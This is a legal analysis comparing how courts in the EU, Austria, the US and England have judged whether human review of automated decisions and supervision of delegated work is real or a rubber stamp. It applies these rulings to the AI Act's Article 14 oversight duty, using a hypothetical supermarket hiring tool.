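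SCHUFA is a worrying precedent for the supermarket chain, because its recruiter approves 99% of the tool's recommendations, which looks a lot like "almost all cases". But that phrase came from a finding about banks in general, and nobody disputed before the court that banks relied heavily on the score. The judges did not consider a reviewer who forms her own view and nearly always reaches the same result as the software. It is doubtful whether such a reviewer "draws strongly" on the tool.

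### The Austrian job centre algorithm

Austria's courts have come closest to answering this question. From 2016, the Austrian employment service developed AMAS, a statistical model that estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work from facts such as age, sex, education, health and previous career. It sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances. The service planned to give most support to the middle group, while people in the low group could not get certain expensive training courses.

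Advisers were supposed to make the final decision, but the national data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its compulsory use could begin in January 2021. The authority argued that internal guidelines did not bind the employment service, and that advisers with shortened appointments might routinely adopt the score. A federal administrative court lifted the ban that December, citing the guidelines and the training. It treated any routine adoption of scores as a separate matter from whether the system was lawful.

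Austria's highest administrative court set that ruling aside two weeks after SCHUFA. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) held that the score could be an automated decision even though advisers made the final decision, since the bank had also made the final decision in SCHUFA. The court accepted that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court therefore had to determine what other factors advisers considered, how much weight they gave them, and how the service intended them to use the score.

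The Austrian reading extended the Luxembourg judgment. SCHUFA produced scores for other companies, whereas the employment service both calculated the score and acted on it. Under this reading, an employer that builds its own ranking tool can be in the same position as a bank that buys a score from an agency.

The case went back to the lower court, which ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS complied with Article 22. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report, gives the court's reasons. An adviser had to interview each jobseeker before settling on an assessment. Training taught advisers to look for factors the model didn't include, such as motivation, debt, housing problems and detailed qualifications. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.

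The advisers could also change the result. In the report's translation, they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The service tracked how often advisers changed a classification, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted scores without independent review. Jobseekers who disagreed could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

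The supermarket chain could copy most of these measures, but the ruling supports them less than it appears to. AMAS ran only as a pilot and never became compulsory. The court saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, which is partly a prediction about their behavior. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the judges rejected that concern because of the service's safeguards. A court with two years of click logs would have better evidence and might be harder to persuade.

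The lower court did not allow an ordinary appeal. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still bring an extraordinary one, but no report of such an appeal has surfaced. The employment service won too late to benefit. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, quotes the service's head, Johannes Kopf, as saying that it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. The service will not revive the project.

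Austria's highest administrative court has since limited how claimants can use SCHUFA. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled in the case of a man who wanted a credit agency to explain his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and a poor score could lead it to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the score, and the lower court had rejected the agency's appeal without establishing whether the company took any decision about the man. The judges held that the possibility of an automatic refusal was not enough, and that there must be findings on a concrete decision, how far the score guided it, and how it affected the person.

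An applicant who sues the supermarket in Austria would therefore have to connect the ranking to his own rejection, because the recruiter's overall approval rate would not be enough. That should be fairly easy in recruitment, where each applicant knows he was turned down, though he may not know that a tool ranked him.

### "So long as a medical director pushes the button"

The best-known American case comes from health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used a system called PxDx to reject claims in bulk. The system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not consider medically necessary. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, and that a single doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours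 at that speed.

Patients sued in California, in the case now known as Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, alleging that the doctors signed off on denials without opening the files. Cigna has said that the tool checks the coding of common, low-cost procedures so that doctors are paid faster, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. No court has found that any doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

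On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Drozd replied that Cigna was reading the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

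When courts review for abuse of discretion under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, they usually defer to an insurer's reading of a plan that gives it discretion, even where they would have read the words differently. Drozd therefore not only preferred the patients' reading but, on the facts alleged, did not think Cigna's was reasonable.

Drozd allowed at least some of the plaintiffs to continue with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans, and some to continue under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, though he let them try again. He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their requests.

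A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The ruling therefore settles what the plan required if the allegations are right, but not whether a doctor who spends a minute on a claim, or opens every tenth file, has made the decision.

The trial date is 30 November 2027, two days before Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment tools in the EU. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs and reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Witnesses are giving evidence jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The proposed timetable gave the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond.

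A federal judge in Minnesota had reasoned similarly in February 2025, in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth. Patients and their families alleged that the insurer used a prediction tool to cut off payment for nursing care. Federal Medicare law blocked several of their claims, but the claims for breach of contract and of good faith survived, partly because the insurance documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions. That judge also did not find that software had replaced them.

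In both American cases, the insurers had told their customers who would decide, and the judges were prepared to hold them to what they had said. Neither court had to decide whether human review of algorithms is generally required, or how good it has to be. If the supermarket's privacy notice told applicants that "an experienced recruiter makes every decision", an American court might find that sentence easier to apply than a statute about oversight.

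### The British test

In the UK, anyone applying the test of "meaningful human involvement" in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ranking job applicants is profiling, so the more the recruiter depends on the ranking, the weaker the supermarket's case.

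The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should take an active part and not just routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh the recommendation, look at all the available data and consider factors the system left out. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

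This guidance comes closer than any of the judgments to answering the question about the recruiter with 396 approvals. Her agreement with the tool is a reason to ask the chain for evidence, and the chain has a problem if it has none. But the regulator wrote the guidance for the old Article 22 and has been revising it to fit the 2025 Act. The guidance does not bind courts, and they do not seem to have ruled on the new statutory phrase yet.

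The consequences of failing the test are also milder in Britain than in the EU. The 2025 Act generally allows solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British supermarket with a hiring tool and a recruiter who only rubber-stamps its recommendations may therefore keep using the tool, as long as the supermarket stops presenting her as the decision-maker and gives applicants these safeguards.

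### Time, information, authority and changed outcomes

The same few facts recur in these cases, although the laws differ. US antitrust courts also look for some of them when deciding whether a state has actively supervised a private body. The table shows how they apply to the recruiter.

| Factor | Suggests a real review | Suggests rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She can read the doubtful files during her shift | The log shows fifty approvals in one minute |
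| Information | She sees the application, the reasons for the ranking and her own interview notes | She sees a name and a score |
| Authority | She can change a ranking herself, and the software keeps the change | She must justify each change to her manager but never an approval |
| Changed outcomes | Her corrections include the tool's known errors | She approved candidates that the tool had ranked using the wrong job description |

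None of these courts set a minimum time. Speed is mainly useful for showing that no real review took place, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Thirty seconds per application is harder to judge, because it may be enough to confirm that a warehouse worker has the required forklift licence but is probably too short to notice that the tool undervalues people with foreign qualifications.

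The information available to the advisers seems to have mattered most in Austria. They met the jobseekers and learned things that were not in the model, so they had a basis for questioning the score. A reviewer who sees only the data the software has already processed can catch obvious mistakes but has little basis for disagreeing. Courts will probably take human reviewers less seriously if employers remove interviews to save money.

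Formal authority to override a system counts for less than it once did. SCHUFA's customers and the Austrian advisers all had full power to depart from the score, and courts still asked whether they used it. The asymmetry in the table is easy to overlook. If a recruiter has to write a paragraph whenever she disagrees and nothing when she agrees, her employer has made agreement easier, regardless of its written policy.

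The approval rate is the hardest factor to interpret, because a careful reviewer's rate depends on how often the tool is right. The passenger software was wrong about at least five people in six, so an officer who approved 99% of its results would clearly not have been doing the job. Suppose the recruitment tool makes eight mistakes in 400 recommendations. A perfect reviewer would approve 392, and a rubber-stamper would approve all 400. The recruiter approved 396. Her four changes may have corrected half the mistakes, or they may have replaced four good recommendations and made things worse. The approval rate is the same either way, so a court would need evidence about which recommendations she changed, and perhaps statistics covering a longer period.

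A court would probably expect the company to explain a near-total approval rate, rather than treat the rate as proof of rubber-stamping. A company with no logs, test results or record of reasons would have little evidence to support its explanation.

### How far do these cases apply to Article 14?

The test under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a decision already made was based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the product, which people must be able to oversee effectively while it is in use. The software firm can therefore breach Article 14 before anyone has applied for a job. It can also comply and then sell the tool to a chain whose recruiter approves everything without reading it.

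Under the GDPR, a company relies on human involvement to escape a restriction, so it needs only enough to show that the decision was not solely automated. The Austrian employment service won because its advisers did enough to take AMAS outside Article 22. The court did not have to decide whether the advisers would have noticed if AMAS treated older women unfairly, which is closer to what Article 14 is about.

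Baum and Laux distinguish between a gate and a switch. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, a person without whom no decision comes out. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate however routine it becomes, so a court has to make a further legal judgment, as in the Amsterdam case, to find that the sign-off was too empty to count. Article 14 requires a switch. An overseer who watches closely and rightly leaves an output alone has no causal effect on it, but Baum and Laux regard such watching as a large part of effective oversight.

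The same arrangement can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the chain holds all rejections for three days while the recruiter watches a good dashboard, opens the 40 most doubtful files out of 400 and corrects six of them. That could well be effective oversight under Article 14. But nobody takes part in the decisions on the 360 files she never opens, so those decisions are probably solely automated under the GDPR, whose recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The chain would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the applicant's explicit consent, which would give the applicant the right to human intervention.

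If a recruiter reads and decides every application herself, the decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The tool may still fall short of Article 14 of the AI Act if she cannot stop it or see rejection rates by sex.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto trace some of this confusion to the legislation. They distinguish the oversight required by the AI Act, the intervention available under the GDPR, and the review that online platforms must provide when users complain about removed content. EU law does not clearly define these terms or explain how they relate. They suggest working out shared definitions across the three laws. Until that happens, lawyers will probably continue to cite cases on one kind of involvement in disputes about another.

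A finding of rubber-stamping under the GDPR could also help an applicant under the AI Act, depending on why the recruiter approved everything. If she had no training, no time or no permission to disagree, the same facts would be evidence that the chain had breached its duty as deployer to appoint a competent, authorised and supported overseer. If she had all three but did not bother to check, the decisions could be solely automated under Article 22 even though the chain had complied with Article 26(2). The applicant would then have to argue that the chain failed to monitor the system or to follow the provider's instructions.

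The courts' reasoning will probably carry over better than their results. In SCHUFA, the CJEU looked past the formal division of roles because a narrow reading would have left people without effective protection. Article 14 expressly requires that systems can be "effectively" overseen, so the court would have even more reason to look past a job title and a sign-off button. It may also rule on the recruiter's approvals under the GDPR first, because Article 22 already applies and the oversight duty for recruitment tools does not start until December 2027.

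## What have courts required before they treat someone as supervising or controlling?

In the rulings on automated decisions, judges looked for a person who took a real part in the decision. Oversight under Article 14 is closer to a relationship in which one party does the work and another can correct or stop it. Courts have examined that relationship in disputes about surgeons, racehorses, patents, car parks and debt claims, none of which involved AI. Each court had its own reason for caring whether the supervision was real, and that reason strongly affected how much supervision it required.

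### Active supervision in US antitrust law

Federal antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or join forces to drive out a rival, but it lets a state replace competition with regulation. Private parties who carry out a state's policy are immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed that policy and actively supervises what they do.

Patrick v. Burget (1988) concerned Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, which had only one hospital. He declined a partnership in the local clinic and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors stopped working with him, and one later requested a peer review that could have ended his right to work at the hospital. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled, as antitrust law requires. An appeals court then held that the doctors were immune because Oregon supervised peer review.

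The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Marshall, held that Oregon was not involved enough to make the doctors' conduct its own. The state health division could make hospitals set up a review procedure but could not overturn a decision. The medical board received notice when a doctor lost privileges but could not restore them. State courts, if they reviewed such decisions at all, would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence supported the decision. Marshall wrote that "some state involvement or monitoring" was not enough, and that officials must "have and exercise" the power to review particular acts and disapprove those that conflict with state policy.

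The U.S. Supreme Court decided *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* four years later, in 1992. The case concerned companies that insure land buyers against defects in ownership. Their private bureaus filed joint rates with state insurance offices, and the rates took effect unless the state objected within a set time, such as 30 days. Wisconsin approved an increase in 1971 but did not receive the justification it had requested until 1978. Its officials gave the 1982 increase only a cursory reading. Montana let new rates take effect immediately on condition that the bureau send more profit data, but there was no evidence that it ever did.

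The appeals court had accepted this because each state had a programme with staff, funding, legal powers and a basic level of activity. The Supreme Court treated those features as a starting point at most. It required the companies to show that officials had taken the necessary steps to determine the specifics of the rates, and held that the "mere potential" for supervision could not replace a decision by the state.

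The standard that failed in Ticor closely resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which is also about equipping the supervisor. An applicant could cite Ticor to illustrate that a well-equipped supervisor can still supervise nothing. But the American rule came from the reasons for antitrust immunity, so the applicant could not use it to read an unstated duty to examine rankings into Article 26(2).

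### The four requirements, applied to the recruiter

The U.S. Supreme Court collected the requirements for active supervision in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015). Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. Six justices held that a state agency run by members of the trade it regulates needs active supervision to be immune from antitrust law. The board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the Court described the test for supervision without applying it.

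A supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure behind it, have the power to veto or modify particular decisions, and actually decide. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market. The test is otherwise flexible and does not require daily involvement or "micromanagement" of every decision.

Under the requirement to review substance, the recruiter would have to compare at least some applications with their scores. Confirming that the tool had used the right job description and scored everyone would not be enough. This requirement only partly fits AI, because the chain's weekly rejection rates by sex are better at revealing discrimination than file-by-file review, and a court that insisted on such review could lead the chain to neglect them.

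The power to veto or modify is easy to apply to AI oversight, because Article 14(4)(d) already requires something similar. A Connecticut example in Ticor is harder to apply. An insurance official testified that he had carefully reviewed a 20% increase but lacked authority to question some expense figures he considered quite high. The Supreme Court sent that part of the case back without deciding it. The recruiter would be in a similar position if she could move candidates up and down but had to accept an "aptitude score" that another supplier's software had fed into the ranking.

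The rule that potential supervision is not enough would cause deployers the most trouble. If the chain's tool sends rejections at midnight unless the recruiter objects, it works much like the insurance rates in Ticor, and her silence would count as supervision only if she had examined something first. Such an arrangement would not necessarily fail, because the Court said it was not questioning systems in which regulators use sampling to supervise comprehensively, or in which supervision lapses infrequently. A recruiter who reads a sensible sample each evening but misses one evening could therefore be supervising actively, even if she never changes a ranking.

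Article 14 gives this requirement little support, since the provider only has to enable people to oversee the system. An applicant would do better to rely on Article 26(5), which requires the deployer to monitor the system.

The last requirement, that the supervisor has no stake in the market, fits AI oversight poorly. The Court based it on the structural risk that dentists would confuse their own interests with the state's, and did not question anyone's good faith. The nearest equivalents to those dentists would be an employee of the software firm who oversees the firm's own tool, or a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly. Article 26(2) does not mention independence, and the Act plainly expects deployers to use their own staff. A judge could still treat such a bonus as evidence that the recruiter lacked real authority or support, but it would not automatically disqualify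 her.

Justice Alito's dissent suggests that an independence rule would be hard to apply. He asked how many dentists amount to a controlling number, whether a dentist who pauses her practice while on the board still participates in the market, and why the Court had singled out this one form of regulatory capture. A rule for AI overseers would raise more such questions, because almost everyone who works for a deployer has some interest in its success.

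More fundamentally, antitrust supervision and Article 14 oversight have different purposes. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, decided the dental case in 2011, *In the Matter of the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*, commissioner Kovacic quoted an earlier judgment that supervision serves "essentially an evidentiary function", meaning that it helps prove the conduct is really state policy. In Ticor, the justices expressly declined to ask how well state regulation works, so a state that carefully approved a foolish price would still have supervised it actively. Article 14 oversight is meant to reduce risk, and a recruiter who diligently approves discriminatory rankings does not reduce it.

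### Racehorses and the FTC's "say-so"

In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under FTC oversight. Racing groups and several states sued under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps that body subordinate.

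The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in November 2022, holding, as Judge Duncan later summarised it, that the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. At the time, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it preferred a different policy. Congress responded by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking arrangement have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

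If the chain lets the recruiter reject a ranking only for a technical fault, such as a missing file, her position resembles the FTC's original one. If she can substitute her own view of who would do the job well, she has something like the power that Congress added.

The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search, issue subpoenas and impose fines. A trainer who contests a charge goes first to arbitration, then to an administrative judge, and then to the FTC if it agrees to hear the case. Suspensions and fines remain in effect in the meantime.

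The Sixth Circuit accepted this because the FTC can use its power over the rules to limit how the Authority enforces them. American Farriers Journal's *HISA Deemed Constitutional by Sixth Circuit* quotes the court's view that the amended law gives the FTC "the final say". The Eighth Circuit reached the same result in 2024. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of a decision it had just made on telephone subsidies.

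The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded on 11 June that the new judgment did not affect its decision. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*, a racing news report, quotes the court's objection that the Authority can do all these things "without the FTC's say-so". The judges thought that reviewing the search and the fine afterwards did not amount to supervising them. FBT Gibbons reports that they also compared the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees a private regulator of stockbrokers. The SEC can enforce the rules itself, withdraw the regulator's registration and remove its directors. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

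The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold. By July 2026 the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority was planning its own petition. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues more broadly in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

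The two sides' reasoning applies fairly closely to a dispute about AI agents. Suppose the chain's hiring agent contacts, screens and rejects candidates by itself, and a manager can rewrite its instructions at any time and review complaints afterwards. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, control over the instructions could be enough to count as supervision. Under the Fifth Circuit's, the manager would also need a way to stop a rejection before it takes effect. The Fifth Circuit was protecting the separation of powers rather than job applicants, but its approach seems closer to Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system during use.

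### A private administrator and a 14-day deadline

The racing cases were sent back because of FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecoms companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company administers the fund and projects the fund's needs each quarter, and the FCC uses those projections to set the telecoms companies' contribution rate. The relevant question was whether the FCC had given away its power to the private company.

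The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the FCC had not unlawfully delegated its power to a private administrator. The administrator worked under the FCC's rules and gave it projections, and the FCC kept the authority to decide. The challengers had complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. Under the FCC's regulations, they count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

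The FCC's mechanism resembles the one in Ticor, where rates also took effect if officials stayed silent, but only the FCC's survived, probably because the courts applied different tests. The insurers in Ticor had to show that the state had made their prices its own, while the FCC only had to remain in charge of a subordinate that did calculations within a policy the FCC had already set.

A deployer could therefore find some support in Consumers' Research if its tool performs a narrow calculation under detailed rules, such as counting years of experience. The analogy is weaker if the tool makes judgments that the rules leave open, such as which applicants would "fit the team."

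### Officers whom somebody else directs and supervises

The US Constitution requires the President to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. Courts therefore have to decide who counts as inferior, and since Edmond v. United States (1997) that has depended largely on how the officer is supervised.

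Edmond concerned judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to a Coast Guard criminal appeals court. The Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The judges qualified because one official could remove them from their judicial duties and a higher court within the executive branch could reverse their decisions, even though no single supervisor had both powers.

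In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court reached a different result for judges at the Patent Office who could cancel patents. The Office's Director could choose which judges heard a case and whether to open it at all, but could not reverse their final decision. The Court held that the judges' unreviewable power was inconsistent with their status as inferior officers. It remedied this by letting the Director review their decisions, and added that the Director did not have to review every one.

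Kennedy v. Braidwood (2025) was about a panel of volunteer experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments US health insurers must cover without charge. Although the statute calls the panel "independent", the Court held 6–3 that its members were inferior officers, because the Secretary of Health could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they bound insurers. The law left at least a year between a recommendation and its effect, which gave the Secretary time to step in.

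A software firm would prefer the standard in Arthrex, where the Director needed the power to reverse decisions but did not have to use it. In Patrick, state officials had to have the power and also exercise it. The standards differ because Arthrex was concerned with accountability, and the public knows whom to blame if the Director lets a bad patent ruling stand. Antitrust courts wanted to know whether the state had in fact made a decision, and an unused power could not prove that.

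Article 14's wording resembles Arthrex in requiring a capability. But the article's purpose is to reduce harm, and blaming the recruiter afterwards does little for the applicants. So a court would probably reject the argument that an override button is enough whether or not anyone can use it sensibly. The software firm would get more help from Arthrex's point that a supervisor can have real control without looking at every decision.

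Applicants could also use Arthrex to argue that the chain's indirect control is not enough if nobody there can change a final ranking. The chain may be able to choose the tool, adjust its settings and decide which vacancies to use it for, but those are roughly the powers the Patent Office's Director already had.

The power to dismiss, which mattered in Edmond and Braidwood, should carry less weight for AI. People who can be fired usually consider what their boss wants before they act. The chain can switch off its ranking tool, but that possibility does not improve the tool's next ranking. Switching it off prevents later errors but does not correct earlier ones.

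US labour law asks whether an employee is a supervisor, because supervisors have no protected right to unionise. In NLRB v. Kentucky River (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether nurses at a mental health facility were supervisors, which under the statute requires "independent judgment". The labour board had refused to count ordinary professional judgment used to direct less skilled staff. The Court rejected that exclusion, but it accepted that an employer's detailed orders can leave so little discretion that no independent judgment remains. A recruiter who may override a machine's ranking only in cases listed in a company manual has similarly little discretion, though the case was about union rights and has no direct bearing on oversight of a machine.

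### "Similar control" in EU procurement law

EU law has its own test of control, which comes from public procurement. Public authorities normally have to invite competing bids before they award a contract, unless the supplier is in substance part of the authority.

Teckal (C-107/98, 1999) is the source of the exception to the rules requiring public authorities to put contracts out to tender. The Italian municipality of Viano gave a contract for heating its buildings to a consortium of municipalities without inviting bids, and a private heating company objected. The Court of Justice held that the tender rules do not apply if the authority exercises control over the supplier "similar to" its control over its own departments, and the supplier does the essential part of its work for the authorities that control it. The Court left the national court to decide whether the consortium met both conditions.

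In Parking Brixen (C-458/03, 2005), the Court found that the town of Brixen in northern Italy lacked similar control over a company even though it owned every share. The town had let the company run two public car parks without holding a tender. Similar control required the power to exert decisive influence over both the company's strategic objectives and its significant decisions. The company had broadened its business, could expand throughout Italy and abroad, and would soon have to admit outside investors. Its board had wide management powers, and the town's influence was essentially that of an ordinary majority shareholder.

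The supermarket chain's contract with the software firm would be the equivalent of owning the shares. The chain has serious power over the firm because it can refuse to renew the licence. But if the firm can change how the tool weighs work experience without asking, and the chain learns of the change only from the next quarter's hiring, the chain lacks influence over a significant decision. The EU Court of Justice used similar reasoning in Parking Brixen.

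"Decisive influence" would be too strict a standard for an overseer under Article 14, whose main task is to notice trouble and stop it. French counsel might press the comparison with Teckal further, because the French versions of both texts use the word "contrôle", which in Teckal clearly means command. But the Court has reason to read the procurement exception narrowly and demand strong control, because the exception allows an authority to avoid competition. That reason does not apply to Article 14.

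### Work done under a solicitor's supervision

The most recent English judgment about supervision arose from an unpaid legal bill. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed over £50,000 from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and hired a second firm to recover it. The second firm's head of commercial litigation drafted the claim, filed it through the court's website and served the later documents. The clients noticed that he did not hold a practising certificate and objected.

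Under the Legal Services Act 2007, it is a crime for an unauthorised person to "carry on" the conduct of litigation, punishable by up to two years in prison. *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (Sheldon, September 2025) held that such a person may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it themselves, even under the solicitor's supervision. The ruling alarmed firms that let experienced clerks start routine debt and injury claims.

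The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026. Birss (2026), in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*, distinguished the "conduct of litigation", which means tasks such as issuing a claim, from "carrying on" that conduct, which means directing and controlling the tasks and taking responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee can therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who keeps that responsibility, because the solicitor is then carrying on the litigation.

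The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve each claim before it goes to court. It later accepted an exception for simple cases, such as routine debts, if the firm has rigorous controls. Birss held that the Act does not require that much prior approval. A solicitor will have to approve work in advance in some circumstances, but in routine work it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and check samples of the work. Birss left the details to the profession's regulators.

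The supervising solicitor in this case gave evidence that he spoke with the employee regularly about individual cases and met him in person every month. Birss thought the solicitor had plainly kept responsibility, but did not examine whether he supervised well. Lady Justice Andrews added that the arrangement must be genuine, so an employee who is not "in truth" acting for the solicitor still commits the offence.

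A deployer could cite Mazur for the idea that supervision should vary with the risk and that sampling can be enough for routine work. The word "commensurate" in Article 14(3) expresses a similar idea. But even in Britain, the case would not help much with the test of "meaningful human involvement" in the 2025 data law. A solicitor can carry on litigation without having seen a particular claim form, whereas an employer who wants to show that a person was meaningfully involved in rejecting an applicant needs evidence about that decision.

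Several of the court's reasons also have no counterpart in AI. Solicitors have delegated work to clerks since Victorian times under detailed professional rules, and the judges inferred that Parliament did not mean to end the practice. They read the offence narrowly because people can go to prison for it. They also thought delegation lowers the cost of justice. Clerks can also tell the solicitor when a case looks unusual. A ranking tool may not flag an application that is unlike anything in its training data, so a monthly meeting about its work would be a much weaker safeguard.

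### Which parts carry over to AI?

The courts required quite different things because they were protecting different interests.

| Test | What the court had to decide | What supervision or control required | Was an unused power enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US active supervision (Patrick, Ticor, North Carolina Dental) | Whether a restriction on competition was the state's own | Review of substance, power to veto or modify, no stake in the market | No, though the Court left room for sampling |
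| US private nondelegation (horse racing, Consumers' Research) | Whether an agency kept a private body subordinate | Final authority over the private body's work | Often, but the Fifth Circuit wants control before enforcement |
| US appointments (Edmond, Arthrex, Braidwood) | Whether an officer was inferior | A superior who can review decisions, usually with some power of removal | Yes |
| EU procurement (Teckal, Parking Brixen) | Whether an authority could skip a tender | Decisive influence over strategy and significant decisions | Not clearly settled by these two cases |
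| English legal services (Mazur) | Who was carrying on the litigation | Direction, control and continuing responsibility | No, but the necessary degree varies |

All of these tests involve the power to change what happens, and judges looked for that power regardless of formal status. North Carolina called its dental board a state agency, Brixen owned all of its company's shares, and Congress called the health panel independent, but these facts did not settle the cases. A court is unlikely to give more weight to a job title such as "AI oversight lead".

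Timing also comes up in many of these cases. The Secretary of Health had a year to block a recommendation, while the FTC could review a trainer's suspension only after it had begun. A court could easily adopt timing as an element under Article 14. The courts' tolerance of selective review also seems safe to carry over. Ticor, Arthrex and Mazur all leave room for a supervisor who does not check everything, which supports the view that Article 14 does not require a person to look at each ranking.

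The requirement that a supervisor have no personal stake should stay in antitrust law unless a legislature adopts it for AI, and the "decisive influence" test should stay in the tender rules. The idea that a supervisor can remain responsible for work they have not seen makes sense for deciding which lawyer answers for a claim, but it would let an AI deployer meet an oversight duty by naming someone to blame.

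None of the American or English judgments binds the Court of Justice, which would probably use them little, if at all. They matter more in American and English courts. An American judge interpreting "oversee" or "supervise" in a state AI law will find few accounts of supervision better developed than those in the antitrust cases, and lawyers for applicants will probably quote "have and exercise" from Patrick. The deployer's best answer will be that the Supreme Court was deciding who deserved immunity from antitrust law, and that a legislature that wanted to require people both to have the power and to use it could have said so in the statute.

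## How closely must a supervisor watch, and when must it step in?

A supervisor with the power to change an outcome must still decide how often to check and when to act. Article 14 of the AI Act uses the words "monitor" and "intervene" but does not specify either. European and American authorities have enforced similar duties against a product certifier, company directors, stockbrokers and a bank, and they disagree mainly about how careless a supervisor can be without breaching them.

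### Breast implants and the "duty to be alert"

Elisabeth Schmitt received silicone breast implants in Germany in December 2008. Their French manufacturer had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to assess its quality system, as EU law required for such products. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV made eight announced visits to the factory. It never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone. Schmitt had her implants removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the problem by checking the invoices and delivery notes.

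The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (C-219/15). In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the court rejected the broadest version of Schmitt's argument. The directive on medical devices required certifiers to inspect periodically, but provided only that they "may" visit unannounced and ask for tests. The court declined to turn these options into general duties.

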